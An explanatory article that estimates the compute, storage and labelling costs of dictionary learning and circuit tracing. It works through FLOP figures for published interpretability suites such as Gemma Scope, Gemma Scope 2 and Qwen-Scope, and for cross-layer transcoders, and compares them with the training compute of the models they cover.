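# The Compute Cost of Dictionary Learning and Circuit Tracing Compared with Training Frontier Models

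## What has to be paid for when a model's internals are mapped?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the predictions are good, but this doesn't show the people training the model how it works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe the computation inside a trained model in terms a person can follow. Two of the field's main techniques are dictionary learning, which breaks a model's internal activity into many small pieces that ideally stand for one concept each, and circuit tracing, which maps how those pieces combine to produce a particular output. Both take a lot of computing. The model being studied is called the subject model. The hard case is a frontier model, one of the most capable and most expensively trained models of its time.

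### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. The numbers the model computes while processing a text, in the residual stream or anywhere else, are its activations. They differ for every token, while the model's parameters stay fixed once training ends.

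A forward pass runs text through the model's layers from first to last. A backward pass works from last to first, computing how much a small change in each internal number would change the output. Using a model takes only forward passes, but training also takes backward passes to determine which way to nudge each parameter.

Early researchers looked for meaning in the neurons, the individual hidden units of an MLP, but kept finding neurons that responded to unrelated things. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls the most famous one, a neuron in an image model that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. If that is right, reading neurons one at a time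 won't work, and researchers must first separate the concepts by training a second network on the activations of the first.

Cammarata once accepted this reasoning and now argues that the field misread the evidence. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If neurons are that readable, some of the compute used for dictionaries is avoidable, but the published compute figures are mostly for dictionaries.

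### Dictionaries and graphs

The basic dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a two-layer network that rebuilds a vector of activations from a few active features out of many. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define it with an encoder and a decoder:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The input x is a vector with n entries. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The output, f(x), has M entries, where M is much larger than n. The decoder then reconstructs the input as x̂, a weighted sum of the columns of W_dec. Each column is a learned direction in the model's activity, called a feature. Lieberum and colleagues call the learned direction a "latent" and use "feature" for the concept it may or may not capture. Training minimises the squared error between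 x and x̂ plus a penalty of λ times the number of non-zero entries in f(x). A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

Four terms describe the size of a mapping effort. M is the dictionary width. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. A site is a place within a layer where researchers train a dictionary; Lieberum and colleagues used the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP. A suite is a set of dictionaries covering many layers and sites of one model or model family. Lieberum and colleagues' suite, Gemma Scope, covers Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models with widths from about 16,000 to about a million.

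An SAE describes a model's state at one point, but not how the model got from one state to the next. A transcoder addresses this, and *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, 2024) presents it as a wider, sparsely active stand-in for an MLP layer. Its equations have the same form as an SAE's, but it takes the MLP's input and is trained to match the MLP's output, so its features replace the layer's computation instead of summarising its result.

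Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, went a step further with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Writing a for the feature activations at a layer, the reconstruction at layer ℓ is a sum over all layers ℓ′ up to and including ℓ:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′)

Every pair of layers in that sum needs its own decoder matrix, which makes a CLT larger than a set of ordinary transcoders with the same number of features.

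Researchers can use transcoders to draw an attribution graph, which maps how strongly each active feature drives the others and the output, for one prompt and one output. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the candidate outputs, and error terms for whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct. In a 2025 overview, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe what happens when the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first activates "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features, and there are also shortcut paths directly from Dallas to Austin. They compare such a graph to an execution trace. It shows how the model handled this prompt, but not how the model stores geography in general.

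### Counting the arithmetic

The unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, and a rule of thumb from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gives it to a good approximation. In a forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the pass costs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because it needs two such products: one to find how the parameter should change, and one to carry the signal down to the layer below. The total is 6:

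training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3. Their product is 5.24 × 10²², and six times that is 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

Hardware time is a more tangible measure of compute. An H100-hour is one hour of use of one Nvidia H100 chip. Ameisen and colleagues assume the chip runs at half its peak speed, which gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per H100-hour. At that rate, training GPT-3 would take about 175,000 H100-hours, or 20 years on one chip.

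The rule leaves out the compute for attention between tokens, which grows with the length of the text. According to Kaplan and colleagues' formulas, the ratio of omitted to counted compute is the context length divided by 12 times the length of the residual stream vector. For a vector of 8,192 numbers, this ratio is about 8% at a context of 8,192 tokens and more than 100% at 131,072 tokens.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and the rule counts only those active parameters. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. *ÜberWeb* (2026) applies the rule to it and gets 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give a figure about 31 times as high.

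Reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on text it has generated, needs a different multiplier. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 8 FLOP per parameter for each generated token, because the model must produce the token and then learn from it. The count rises to 10 if a separate reference model also scores the token.

### The bill, item by item

| Item | Grows with | Counted in | Paid |
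|---|---|---|---|
| Running the subject model to collect activations | Active parameters × tokens | FLOP | Once per model |
| Storing the activations | Tokens × vector length × sites | Bytes | Once per model |
| Training the dictionaries | Width × vector length × tokens, for every dictionary | FLOP | Once per model |
| Labelling the features | Number of features | FLOP or working hours | Once per model |
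| Computing attribution graphs | Active features × cost of a backward pass | FLOP | Once per prompt |
| Reading the graphs | Size and number of graphs | Working hours or FLOP | Once per prompt |

Collecting activations takes little compute relative to training. The subject model stays frozen, so it needs only forward passes, which take 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, compared with 6 in training. The ratio of collection compute to training compute is therefore the number of tokens collected divided by three times the number of training tokens. Most of the Gemma Scope dictionaries used 8 billion tokens. Collecting that many from GPT-3 would take 2 × 174.6 billion × 8 billion = 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.9% of its training compute. For a model trained on 36 trillion tokens, the figure that *ÜberWeb* lists for two small Qwen3 models, the ratio is below 0.01%. Covering the whole model takes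 no extra arithmetic because, as Ameisen and colleagues point out, one forward pass supplies the activations of every layer, though moving them all off the chips takes far more network bandwidth.

FLOP counts leave out storage, which can be a real obstacle. Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 tebibytes of disk to store activations for 8 billion tokens at a single site in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They stored them because they wanted to retrain dictionaries with different settings, and keeping activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them once more. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes for its next suite. Groups without that much disk space can keep a small buffer of activations and refill it as training uses it up, which Lindsey and colleagues recommend for most researchers. However, these groups must run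 the subject model again for each new round of dictionary training.

The same rule of thumb gives the compute needed to train a dictionary. An SAE's encoder and decoder each hold width × vector length parameters, so training takes roughly 6 × 2 × width × vector length FLOP per token. This slightly overcounts, because no signal has to travel back into the frozen subject model. The subject model's size affects this figure only through the length of its vectors. The total grows because a suite needs a dictionary for every layer and site, often at several widths and sparsity levels. Much of the arithmetic is multiplication by zero, and a sparse kernel, which is chip code that computes only with the active features, skips a good part of it.

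A trained dictionary is a list of numbered directions without names, so a person or another model has to look at the texts that activate each one and write a description. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) labelled features by hand, using transcoders with 163,840 features each. Hand-labelling is feasible for the features in a handful of circuits, but at one minute per feature, a complete dictionary of that width would take 2,730 hours, or about 68 working weeks. Anyone who wants full coverage therefore uses a language model for the labelling, which adds to the compute required.

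The remaining work must be repeated for every prompt. Computing a graph takes a number of backward passes through the subject model proportional to the number of active features. Someone then has to read the graph, which often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges even after Ameisen and colleagues prune the weak connections. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues still listed automating this analysis as an open question.

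The cost of explaining one prompt is the up-front cost divided by the total number of prompts studied, plus the cost of producing and reading one graph. Ameisen and colleagues justify the up-front cost of CLTs on these grounds. When the dictionaries are used heavily, they add little to the cost per prompt, and most of it comes from producing and reading the graph. A model may also need more than one round of dictionary training. Lieberum and colleagues trained most of Gemma Scope on the base versions of Gemma 2, then trained further SAEs on a version tuned to follow instructions, for comparison.

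### A percentage of whose training?

Laboratories often report the compute used for interpretability as a percentage of training compute, which is meaningful only if the reader knows which model's training is the baseline. Lieberum and colleagues reported that Gemma Scope used over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, a model the suite does not cover. Google DeepMind (2024), announcing the same suite, gave the figure as about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, which is one of the models it covers.

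Comparing the dictionaries with other models changes the percentage much more. If they took 20% of GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, they used about 6.3 × 10²² FLOP. That is 117% of the 5.4 × 10²² FLOP that *ÜberWeb* estimates for Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, but about 5% of the compute for Trinity Large. The 15% figure leaves out the compute spent on generating distillation labels, the outputs of a larger model that Gemma 2 9B learned to imitate. Counting that compute as part of Gemma 2 9B's training would lower the percentage.

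## What did the published dictionary suites cost to train?

Lieberum and colleagues gave Gemma Scope's compute only as percentages of another model's training compute. But they also listed the width, location and token count of every dictionary, which is enough to calculate the FLOP and check those percentages.

### One dictionary

Multiplying the per-token cost of training an SAE by the number of training tokens gives

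FLOP ≈ 6 × (2 × width × vector length) × tokens

The dictionary that accounts for most of Gemma Scope has 131,072 features (131K) and was trained on 8 billion tokens. *Gemma 2* (2024), the Gemma Team's technical report on the subject models, lists a vector length of 3,584 for the 9-billion-parameter model.

- Parameters: 2 × 131,072 × 3,584 = 940 million
- FLOP per token: 6 × 940 million = 5.64 billion
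- Total: 5.64 × 10⁹ × 8 × 10⁹ = 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That is about 25 H100-hours at half of peak speed.

A timing that Lieberum and colleagues reported provides an independent check on the formula. Eight TPUv3 chips, an older generation of Google's AI processors, took 45 milliseconds to process one batch of 4,096 tokens for a 131K-wide SAE, running at 50.8% of their peak speed. The formula gives 5.64 × 10⁹ × 4,096 = 2.31 × 10¹³ FLOP for that batch. Google rates the TPUv3 at 123 trillion FLOP per second, so the chips performed 8 × 1.23 × 10¹⁴ × 0.508 × 0.045 = 2.25 × 10¹³ FLOP, within 3% of the formula's result. Lieberum and colleagues don't name the subject model, but only the 9-billion-parameter model fits. Gemma 2 2B has shorter vectors and would need about a third less arithmetic, while the 27-billion-parameter model would need nearly 30% more. At 45 milliseconds a batch, 8 billion tokens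 take about 24 hours.

The factor of 6 covers six large matrix products per token, including one that training can skip because the subject model is frozen. Leaving it out lowers the compute by a sixth and implies a utilisation of 43%, well below the reported 50.8%, so Lieberum and colleagues probably counted all six. The totals below also count all six so that they can be compared with the published percentages.

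### Adding up Gemma Scope

For the two smaller Gemma 2 models, the suite has dictionaries at three sites in every layer. Vectors at the MLP output and the residual stream have the model's ordinary length. At the attention site, the SAE takes the outputs of all the attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention part) laid end to end, so its input length is the number of heads times the size of each head's output. That length is 2,048 for Gemma 2 2B and 4,096 for Gemma 2 9B.

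For the 9-billion-parameter model, the three lengths add up to 3,584 + 3,584 + 4,096 = 11,264. One 131K-wide dictionary at every site in all 42 layers then takes

12 × 131,072 × 11,264 × 42 × 8 × 10⁹ = 5.95 × 10²¹ FLOP

Lieberum and colleagues trained several versions of each dictionary with different sparsity penalties, so that users could choose between fewer active features and a more accurate reconstruction. They count more than 400 combinations of location and width and more than 2,000 SAEs in total, or about five versions per combination. The table applies the same arithmetic to every dictionary they list, with five sparsity levels for each. The 16K-wide dictionaries were trained on 4 billion tokens, the million-wide ones on 16 billion and all the others on 8 billion.

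| Part of Gemma Scope | Dictionaries per sparsity level | FLOP per sparsity level | FLOP for five levels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131K wide, every layer and site | 126 | 5.95 × 10²¹ | 2.98 × 10²² | 50% |
| Million-wide, three layers each of 2B and 9B | 6 | 3.56 × 10²¹ | 1.78 × 10²² | 30% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65K wide, every layer and site | 78 | 1.09 × 10²¹ | 5.4 × 10²¹ | 9% |
| 16K wide, every layer and site of 2B and 9B, plus transcoders for 2B | 230 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 5% |
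| Other widths, one middle layer each of 2B and 9B | 8 | 5.1 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 4% |
| Gemma 2 27B, 131K wide, three layers | 3 | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 8.7 × 10²⁰ | 1.5% |
| Instruction-tuned 9B, 16K and 131K wide, three layers | 6 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 7.2 × 10²⁰ | 1% |
| Total | 457 | 1.20 × 10²² | 5.99 × 10²² | 100% |

The total is about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 33,000 H100-hours. The list of dictionaries used to calculate it matches the published description of the suite. Excluding transcoders, the list has 431 SAEs with a combined 34 million features per sparsity level, and Lieberum and colleagues report more than 400 SAEs and more than 30 million features.

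One line of the table accounts for half of the training compute. Another 30% comes from the million-wide dictionaries, of which there are only six per sparsity level. Each is eight times as wide as a 131K dictionary and trained on twice as many tokens, so it takes 16 times as much compute at the same location. Half of the dictionaries are 16K wide, and together they account for only 5% of the compute. A smaller laboratory could train a narrow dictionary for every layer and site with far less compute than a full range of widths would take.

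### Checking the two percentages

GPT-3's training took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, so the calculated total is 19% of that, slightly below the paper's "over 20%". Small changes to the assumptions would remove the difference. Lieberum and colleagues used a different range of sparsity penalties for the million-wide dictionaries, and if they trained six versions of these instead of five, the total would be 6.35 × 10²² FLOP, or 20.2%. Including tuning runs and failed runs would also raise the total.

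The other percentage is the suite's share of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. The Gemma Team trained that model on 8 trillion tokens, and it has 8.32 billion parameters excluding its embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × 8.32 × 10⁹ × 8 × 10¹² = 4.0 × 10²³ FLOP. The suite used 15.0% of that amount, or 13.5% if the embeddings are counted. Lieberum and colleagues gave about 15% when they announced the suite. The two published percentages therefore agree with each other and with the table, and 6 × 10²² FLOP is probably right to within about 10%.

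The 15% is easy to misread as the cost of mapping Gemma 2 9B. It is the cost of the whole suite, including the dictionaries for the other two models, divided by the training compute of one of them. Splitting the total by subject model gives very different shares:

| Subject model | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Its dictionaries (FLOP) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 trillion | 2.4 × 10²² | 1.4 × 10²² | 59% |
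| Gemma 2 9B | 8 trillion | 4.0 × 10²³ | 4.5 × 10²² | 11% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 13 trillion | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 8.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.04% |

The figure for the largest model is low mostly because the suite covers only one site in each of three layers, out of the model's 46.

The announcement also left out the compute for distillation labels. The Gemma Team say they aimed to distill a 27-billion-parameter model into the 9-billion-parameter one. If Gemma 2 27B was the teacher, generating labels for 8 trillion tokens took 2 × 26.0 × 10⁹ × 8 × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than training the smaller model did. Counting both training and label generation would cut the suite's share from 15% to about 7%.

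### Suite cost as a fraction of training

The same arithmetic works for any suite with uniform coverage. Suppose a model has L layers and vectors of length n, and researchers train dictionaries of width M at S sites per layer, in V versions each, on D_dict tokens. The suite then takes

12 × L × S × V × M × n × D_dict

The subject model's own training took 6 × parameters × D_train, where D_train is its number of training tokens. For the standard transformer design, Kaplan and colleagues approximate the number of parameters outside the embeddings as 12 × L × n². Dividing one expression by the other gives

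suite ÷ training ≈ (S × V ÷ 6) × (M ÷ n) × (D_dict ÷ D_train)

A deeper model needs more dictionaries, but it also has proportionally more parameters to train, so the number of layers doesn't affect the ratio of dictionary training compute to model training compute. That ratio depends on the number of dictionaries per layer, their width relative to the model's vectors, and the amount of text used to train them relative to the amount used to train the model.

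The 6 in the formula depends on the model's proportions. Gemma 2 9B has unusually large MLPs, which gives it about 15.4 × L × n² parameters and turns the 6 into 7.7. Its 131K-wide dictionaries have S = 3, V = 5, M ÷ n = 36.6 and D_dict ÷ D_train = 0.001, so

(3 × 5 ÷ 7.7) × 36.6 × 0.001 = 7.1%

The direct count is 7.4%, because the vectors at the attention site are a little longer than the rest. For the 65K-wide dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, the formula gives 23% and the direct count 22%. These dictionaries are narrower, even relative to the model's shorter vectors, but their share is three times as high. This is mainly because Gemma 2 2B was trained on a quarter as much text, while the dictionaries were still trained on 8 billion tokens.

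Much of the compute for a suite goes to repeating the training at different sites and sparsity levels. With one site and one sparsity level, 131K-wide dictionaries for all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B would take 42 × 4.5 × 10¹⁹ = 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 0.5% of the model's training compute. Covering all three sites roughly triples this, and using five sparsity levels multiplies it by five again. Researchers who already know which site and sparsity they want can skip most of these runs. Lieberum and colleagues were building a resource for people whose needs they couldn't predict, and they considered coverage of every layer and sublayer essential for tracing circuits.

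The number of training tokens is also a choice, and it varies widely. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes work on a trillion-parameter model by Goodfire, an interpretability company. It reports that tens of millions of tokens are enough to train useful SAEs on smaller models, and that only very large models need billions. Gemma Scope used at least 4 billion tokens per dictionary even for its smallest subject model. Because cost is proportional to the number of tokens, this difference changes the cost by a factor of roughly a hundred.

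### Why store 20 pebibytes?

Gemma Scope's activations filled about 20 pebibytes of disk (a pebibyte is about 1.13 × 10¹⁵ bytes). Each number takes 4 bytes at the 32-bit precision that Lieberum and colleagues used. For 8 billion tokens at every site and layer of the two smaller models, the requirement is

8 × 10⁹ × 4 × (11,264 × 42 + 6,656 × 26) = 2.07 × 10¹⁶ bytes

or about 18 pebibytes, close to the 17 they report. The rest went on the longer runs for million-wide dictionaries, the 27-billion-parameter model and a reserve of extra tokens.

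Computing these activations took at most 8.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1.5% of the compute used to train the dictionaries. This covers running Gemma 2 2B and 9B over 16 billion tokens each, and Gemma 2 27B and the instruction-tuned 9B over 8 billion each. Nearly half of it went to Gemma 2 27B, which needed a forward pass through most of its layers to produce activations from just three.

Collecting activations takes so little compute only because hundreds of dictionaries share them. A single run of Gemma 2 9B over 8 billion tokens takes 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about three times as much as training one 131K-wide dictionary on the resulting activations. If the team had rerun the model for every dictionary, collection would have used more compute than any other step. Instead, they saved one copy of the activations and reused it for every width and sparsity level. Lieberum and colleagues expect generating activations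 on the fly to be a better choice if disk space is limited, the disks are slow, or the team knows every training setting in advance.

Slow disks are an obstacle because an SAE does so little computation on each vector. A batch of 4,096 vectors from Gemma 2 9B is 59 megabytes, and at one batch every 45 milliseconds a single training job reads 1.3 gigabytes per second. Five jobs at different sparsity levels would need five times that if each read the disk separately. The team used a set of servers that read the data once for each site and layer and passed it to all the jobs from a shared buffer. A job that fell behind could get the batches it had missed when the servers looped through the data again.

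### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind released a much larger suite in December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs at the same three sites as before, in widths of 16K and 256K, each with target L0 values of 10 and 100. Every layer also has transcoders with the same widths and targets, both with and without a skip connection (a direct linear path from input to output). Four layers of each model have a wider range of dictionaries, including million-wide SAEs on the residual stream. The suite also contains dictionaries that span several layers, including cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

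Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* adds that each dictionary trained on a base model has a counterpart for the chat version. These counterparts took less compute than a second full set would have, because McDougall and colleagues started with the finished base dictionaries and fine-tuned them on conversations. The chat dictionaries in the first suite were trained separately on billions of tokens.

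Gemma Scope 2 involved about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than 1 trillion trained parameters, according to Google DeepMind's 2025 public announcement. Neither the announcement nor the technical paper gives a FLOP total. The paper also doesn't list the number of training tokens, which is needed to calculate training compute, so an estimate has to assume one.

The layer counts and vector lengths of the Gemma 3 models are public. In the largest, the three sites have lengths of 5,376, 5,376 and 4,096 across 62 layers, or 920,576 numbers per token. The same sum for all five models is 1.86 million. The estimate then runs as follows:

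- One SAE of each width at every location: 2 × (16,384 + 262,144) × 1.86 million = 1.03 trillion parameters
- Both L0 targets: 2.07 trillion parameters
- Transcoders on every layer, with two widths, two L0 targets and two skip options: 1.44 trillion parameters
- Training on 8 billion tokens each: 6 × 3.51 × 10¹² × 8 × 10⁹ = 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP

This figure is nearly three times the training compute of the first Gemma Scope and more than half of GPT-3's. It excludes the four-layer sets, the fine-tuning for chat models and everything that spans several layers, so the total was higher if the token count is right.

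The storage figure somewhat supports the figure of 8 billion tokens. Transcoders also need the MLP inputs, which brings the total to 2.5 million numbers per token, or 10 megabytes at 32-bit precision. At that size, 110 petabytes would hold about 11 billion tokens. Some of the space presumably went to chat data and reserves, as it did in 2024. But if the team stored the numbers at 16-bit precision, the same disks would hold twice as many tokens, and the compute could be up to twice as high.

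The announced parameter count is probably too low. One SAE of each width at every location already accounts for the "over 1 trillion", without counting any second sparsity level or transcoder. The first suite's count seems to follow the same convention. Lieberum and colleagues reported hundreds of billions of parameters, which fits the 224 billion in one sparsity level better than the 1.1 trillion in all five. Multiplying either announced figure by 6 and by the token count would give a total several times too low.

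Most users need only a small part of the *Gemma Scope 2* suite. Google's model card recommends the four-layer sets for anyone not doing full circuit analysis, and generally suggests widths of 64K or 256K. The dictionaries on every layer, which took far more compute to train in total, are mainly for circuit tracing.

### Other open suites

No other open suite comes with a compute total, though some of the totals can be worked out. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give enough detail for their Qwen3-Instruct SAE suite, which covers chat versions of three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model they trained dictionaries of two widths at three sites in all 28 layers, with two sparsity levels, on 5 billion tokens:

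12 × 2,048 × (16,384 + 65,536) × 28 × 3 × 2 × 5 × 10⁹ = 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP

Dictionaries for the 4-billion-parameter model, at one width and one sparsity level, add 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Those for nine residual-stream layers of the 8-billion-parameter model add 2.6 × 10²⁰, and the remaining layers are still to come. The total is 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 4% of Gemma Scope's. The training ran on 14 Nvidia H20 chips, but He and colleagues don't say for how long. It would take about 1,300 hours on one H100 running at half its peak speed.

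If the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 36 trillion tokens, like the small Qwen3 models that *ÜberWeb* lists, its training took 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, and training its dictionaries took about 0.5% as much compute. The 65K-wide set for Gemma 2 2B took 22% as much compute as training Gemma 2 2B itself. The two models are similar in size, but the Qwen3 model trained on 18 times as much text, and its dictionaries covered fewer sparsity levels and trained on fewer tokens.

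The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, covered seven models, the largest with 35 billion parameters, by working only on the residual stream. They trained two groups of dictionaries per model, covering every layer, for 544 in total. They describe the training text as in-house pretraining data and give no token count or hardware hours. Two of the models are mixtures of experts whose residual-stream vectors have 2,048 numbers, the same length as in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. At equal dictionary width and token count, a dictionary for one layer of a 30-billion-parameter mixture therefore takes no more compute to train than one for the much smaller model. The Qwen Team used some of the compute this saved to train wider dictionaries on the mixtures, with up to 64 features for every number in the vector.

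The table gives each suite's compute per billion tokens, which can be calculated from its coverage even when its token count is missing. The two FLOP columns are calculated, and the last column is what the developers reported. A dash means the source named in the row, or in the text above, gives no figure.

| Suite | Coverage | Widths | Tokens per dictionary | FLOP per billion tokens | Total FLOP | Reported compute |
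|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B at three sites; three layers of 27B | 16K to 1M | 4 to 16 billion | 6.7 × 10²¹ | 6.0 × 10²² | Over 20% of GPT-3's training; about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's |
| Llama Scope (2024), as listed by He and colleagues | Every layer of Llama 3.1 8B at three sites, plus transcoders | 32K, 128K | — | 1.0 × 10²¹ | — | — |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025), every-layer SAEs and transcoders only | Five Gemma 3 base models | 16K, 256K | — | 2.1 × 10²² | 1.7 × 10²³ if 8 billion tokens | — |
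| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Every layer of seven Qwen models, residual stream only | 32K to 128K | — | 1.5 × 10²¹ | — | — |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (2026) | Every layer of two Qwen3 models at three sites; nine layers of a third | 16K, 65K | 5 to 9 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 14 H20 chips, no hours |

The Llama Scope row assumes one sparsity level. The every-layer part of Gemma Scope 2 takes about 14 times as much compute per token as Qwen-Scope, although the largest subject models are of similar size. Gemma Scope 2 needs more because it covers more sites, uses wider dictionaries and trains more versions.

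Neuronpedia, a website that hosts dictionaries for public use, also lists sets for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3 without costs.

Few papers in this literature report hardware hours, which can be a poor guide to the amount of arithmetic. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports them for two single dictionaries, trained with the same software on the same 80 gigabytes of text. One, for a layer of Qwen3-1.7B, took 116 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100. If a token averages four bytes, the text is about 20 billion tokens, and the formula gives 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 115 chip-hours at half the A100's rated speed. The agreement is partly luck, because the estimate leaves out running the subject model, which would have taken about as much arithmetic again. The other dictionary, for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, took 352 chip-hours, three times as long, although the formula gives 44% fewer FLOP for it. The formula's figure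 is lower because that model has shorter vectors and each dictionary's width was set at 64 times the vector length.

The largest open models have only individual dictionaries rather than suites, as do the proprietary GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Goodfire trained one SAE on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B and another on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. In 2025 it released two for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes these two SAEs but doesn't give their widths, token counts or compute.

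Goodfire gives more detail about its work on Kimi K2 Thinking, the trillion-parameter model. It collected activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression. Ten machines with eight GPUs each did this in six hours, or 480 GPU-hours. A more naive method would have taken close to a week on the same hardware. The company doesn't give the width of the dictionary it then trained. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion parameters per token, so a full forward pass over 3 billion tokens takes 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training a 131K-wide dictionary on its 7,168-dimensional activation vectors would take 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so with only one layer to map, running the model would take more than five times as much compute as training the dictionary.

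## How much more do cross-layer transcoders cost?

Nearly all the compute estimates so far are for single-layer dictionaries, which can be trained separately. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) covers every layer at once, and most of the extra compute it needs goes to the decoders that let its features write to many layers.

### Counting the decoders

In a 42-layer model, a CLT feature at the first layer has 42 decoder vectors, a feature at layer 10 has 33, and a feature at the last layer has one. Sharing a single vector across layers would save a lot, but *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024) found that most features' directions change substantially from layer to layer.

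In a model with L layers, a CLT feature has (L + 1) ÷ 2 decoder vectors on average. A feature in an ordinary per-layer transcoder has one. Both kinds have one encoder vector. For N features in total across all layers, and vectors of length n, the parameter counts are

per-layer transcoders: 2 × N × n

CLT: N × n × (L + 3) ÷ 2

The decoders of a CLT therefore hold about L ÷ 2 times as many parameters as those of per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. Counting the encoders too, the ratio is (L + 3) ÷ 4, which is about 7 for a 26-layer model and 11 for a 42-layer one. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, as before:

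CLT training ≈ 3 × N × n × (L + 3) × tokens

If each layer keeps the same number of features, N grows with L, and the cost grows with the square of depth.

Depth cancelled out of the ratio between a single-layer suite's compute and the subject model's training compute. For a CLT it doesn't. Dividing by the standard approximation for training compute gives

CLT ÷ training ≈ ((L + 3) ÷ 24) × (features per layer ÷ n) × (D_dict ÷ D_train)

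With the other two ratios held fixed, a model twice as deep needs nearly twice the share.

### Anthropic's estimates for Gemma 2

Ameisen and colleagues published cost estimates for CLTs on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For the smaller one they assume 2 million features and 1 billion training tokens. The model has 26 layers and vectors of 2,304 numbers, so the formula gives:

- Parameters: 2 × 10⁶ × 2,304 × 14.5 = 66.8 billion
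- FLOP: 6 × 66.8 × 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 4.0 × 10²⁰

Their figure is 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly 210 H100-hours at half of peak speed. For the larger model, with 42 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers, they assume 5 million features and 3 billion tokens:

- Parameters: 5 × 10⁶ × 3,584 × 22.5 = 403 billion
- FLOP: 6 × 403 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10⁹ = 7.3 × 10²¹

The estimate is 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly 3,844 H100-hours. In both cases, the formula's result is about 5% higher than the estimate, which is close enough to show that the estimates are based on dense arithmetic, in which the chips multiply the zeros too.

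Anthropic's figures for the CLTs equal 1.6% of the training compute worked out earlier for Gemma 2 2B (2.4 × 10²² FLOP) and 1.7% of that for Gemma 2 9B (4.0 × 10²³ FLOP). The shares are small only because the CLTs train on so little text, about one token for every 2,000 used to train the 2B model and every 2,700 used to train the 9B model. The CLTs have 33 and 48 times as many parameters as their respective models, excluding embeddings. At the 8 billion tokens that Gemma Scope used for most of its dictionaries, the shares would be 13% and 4.6%.

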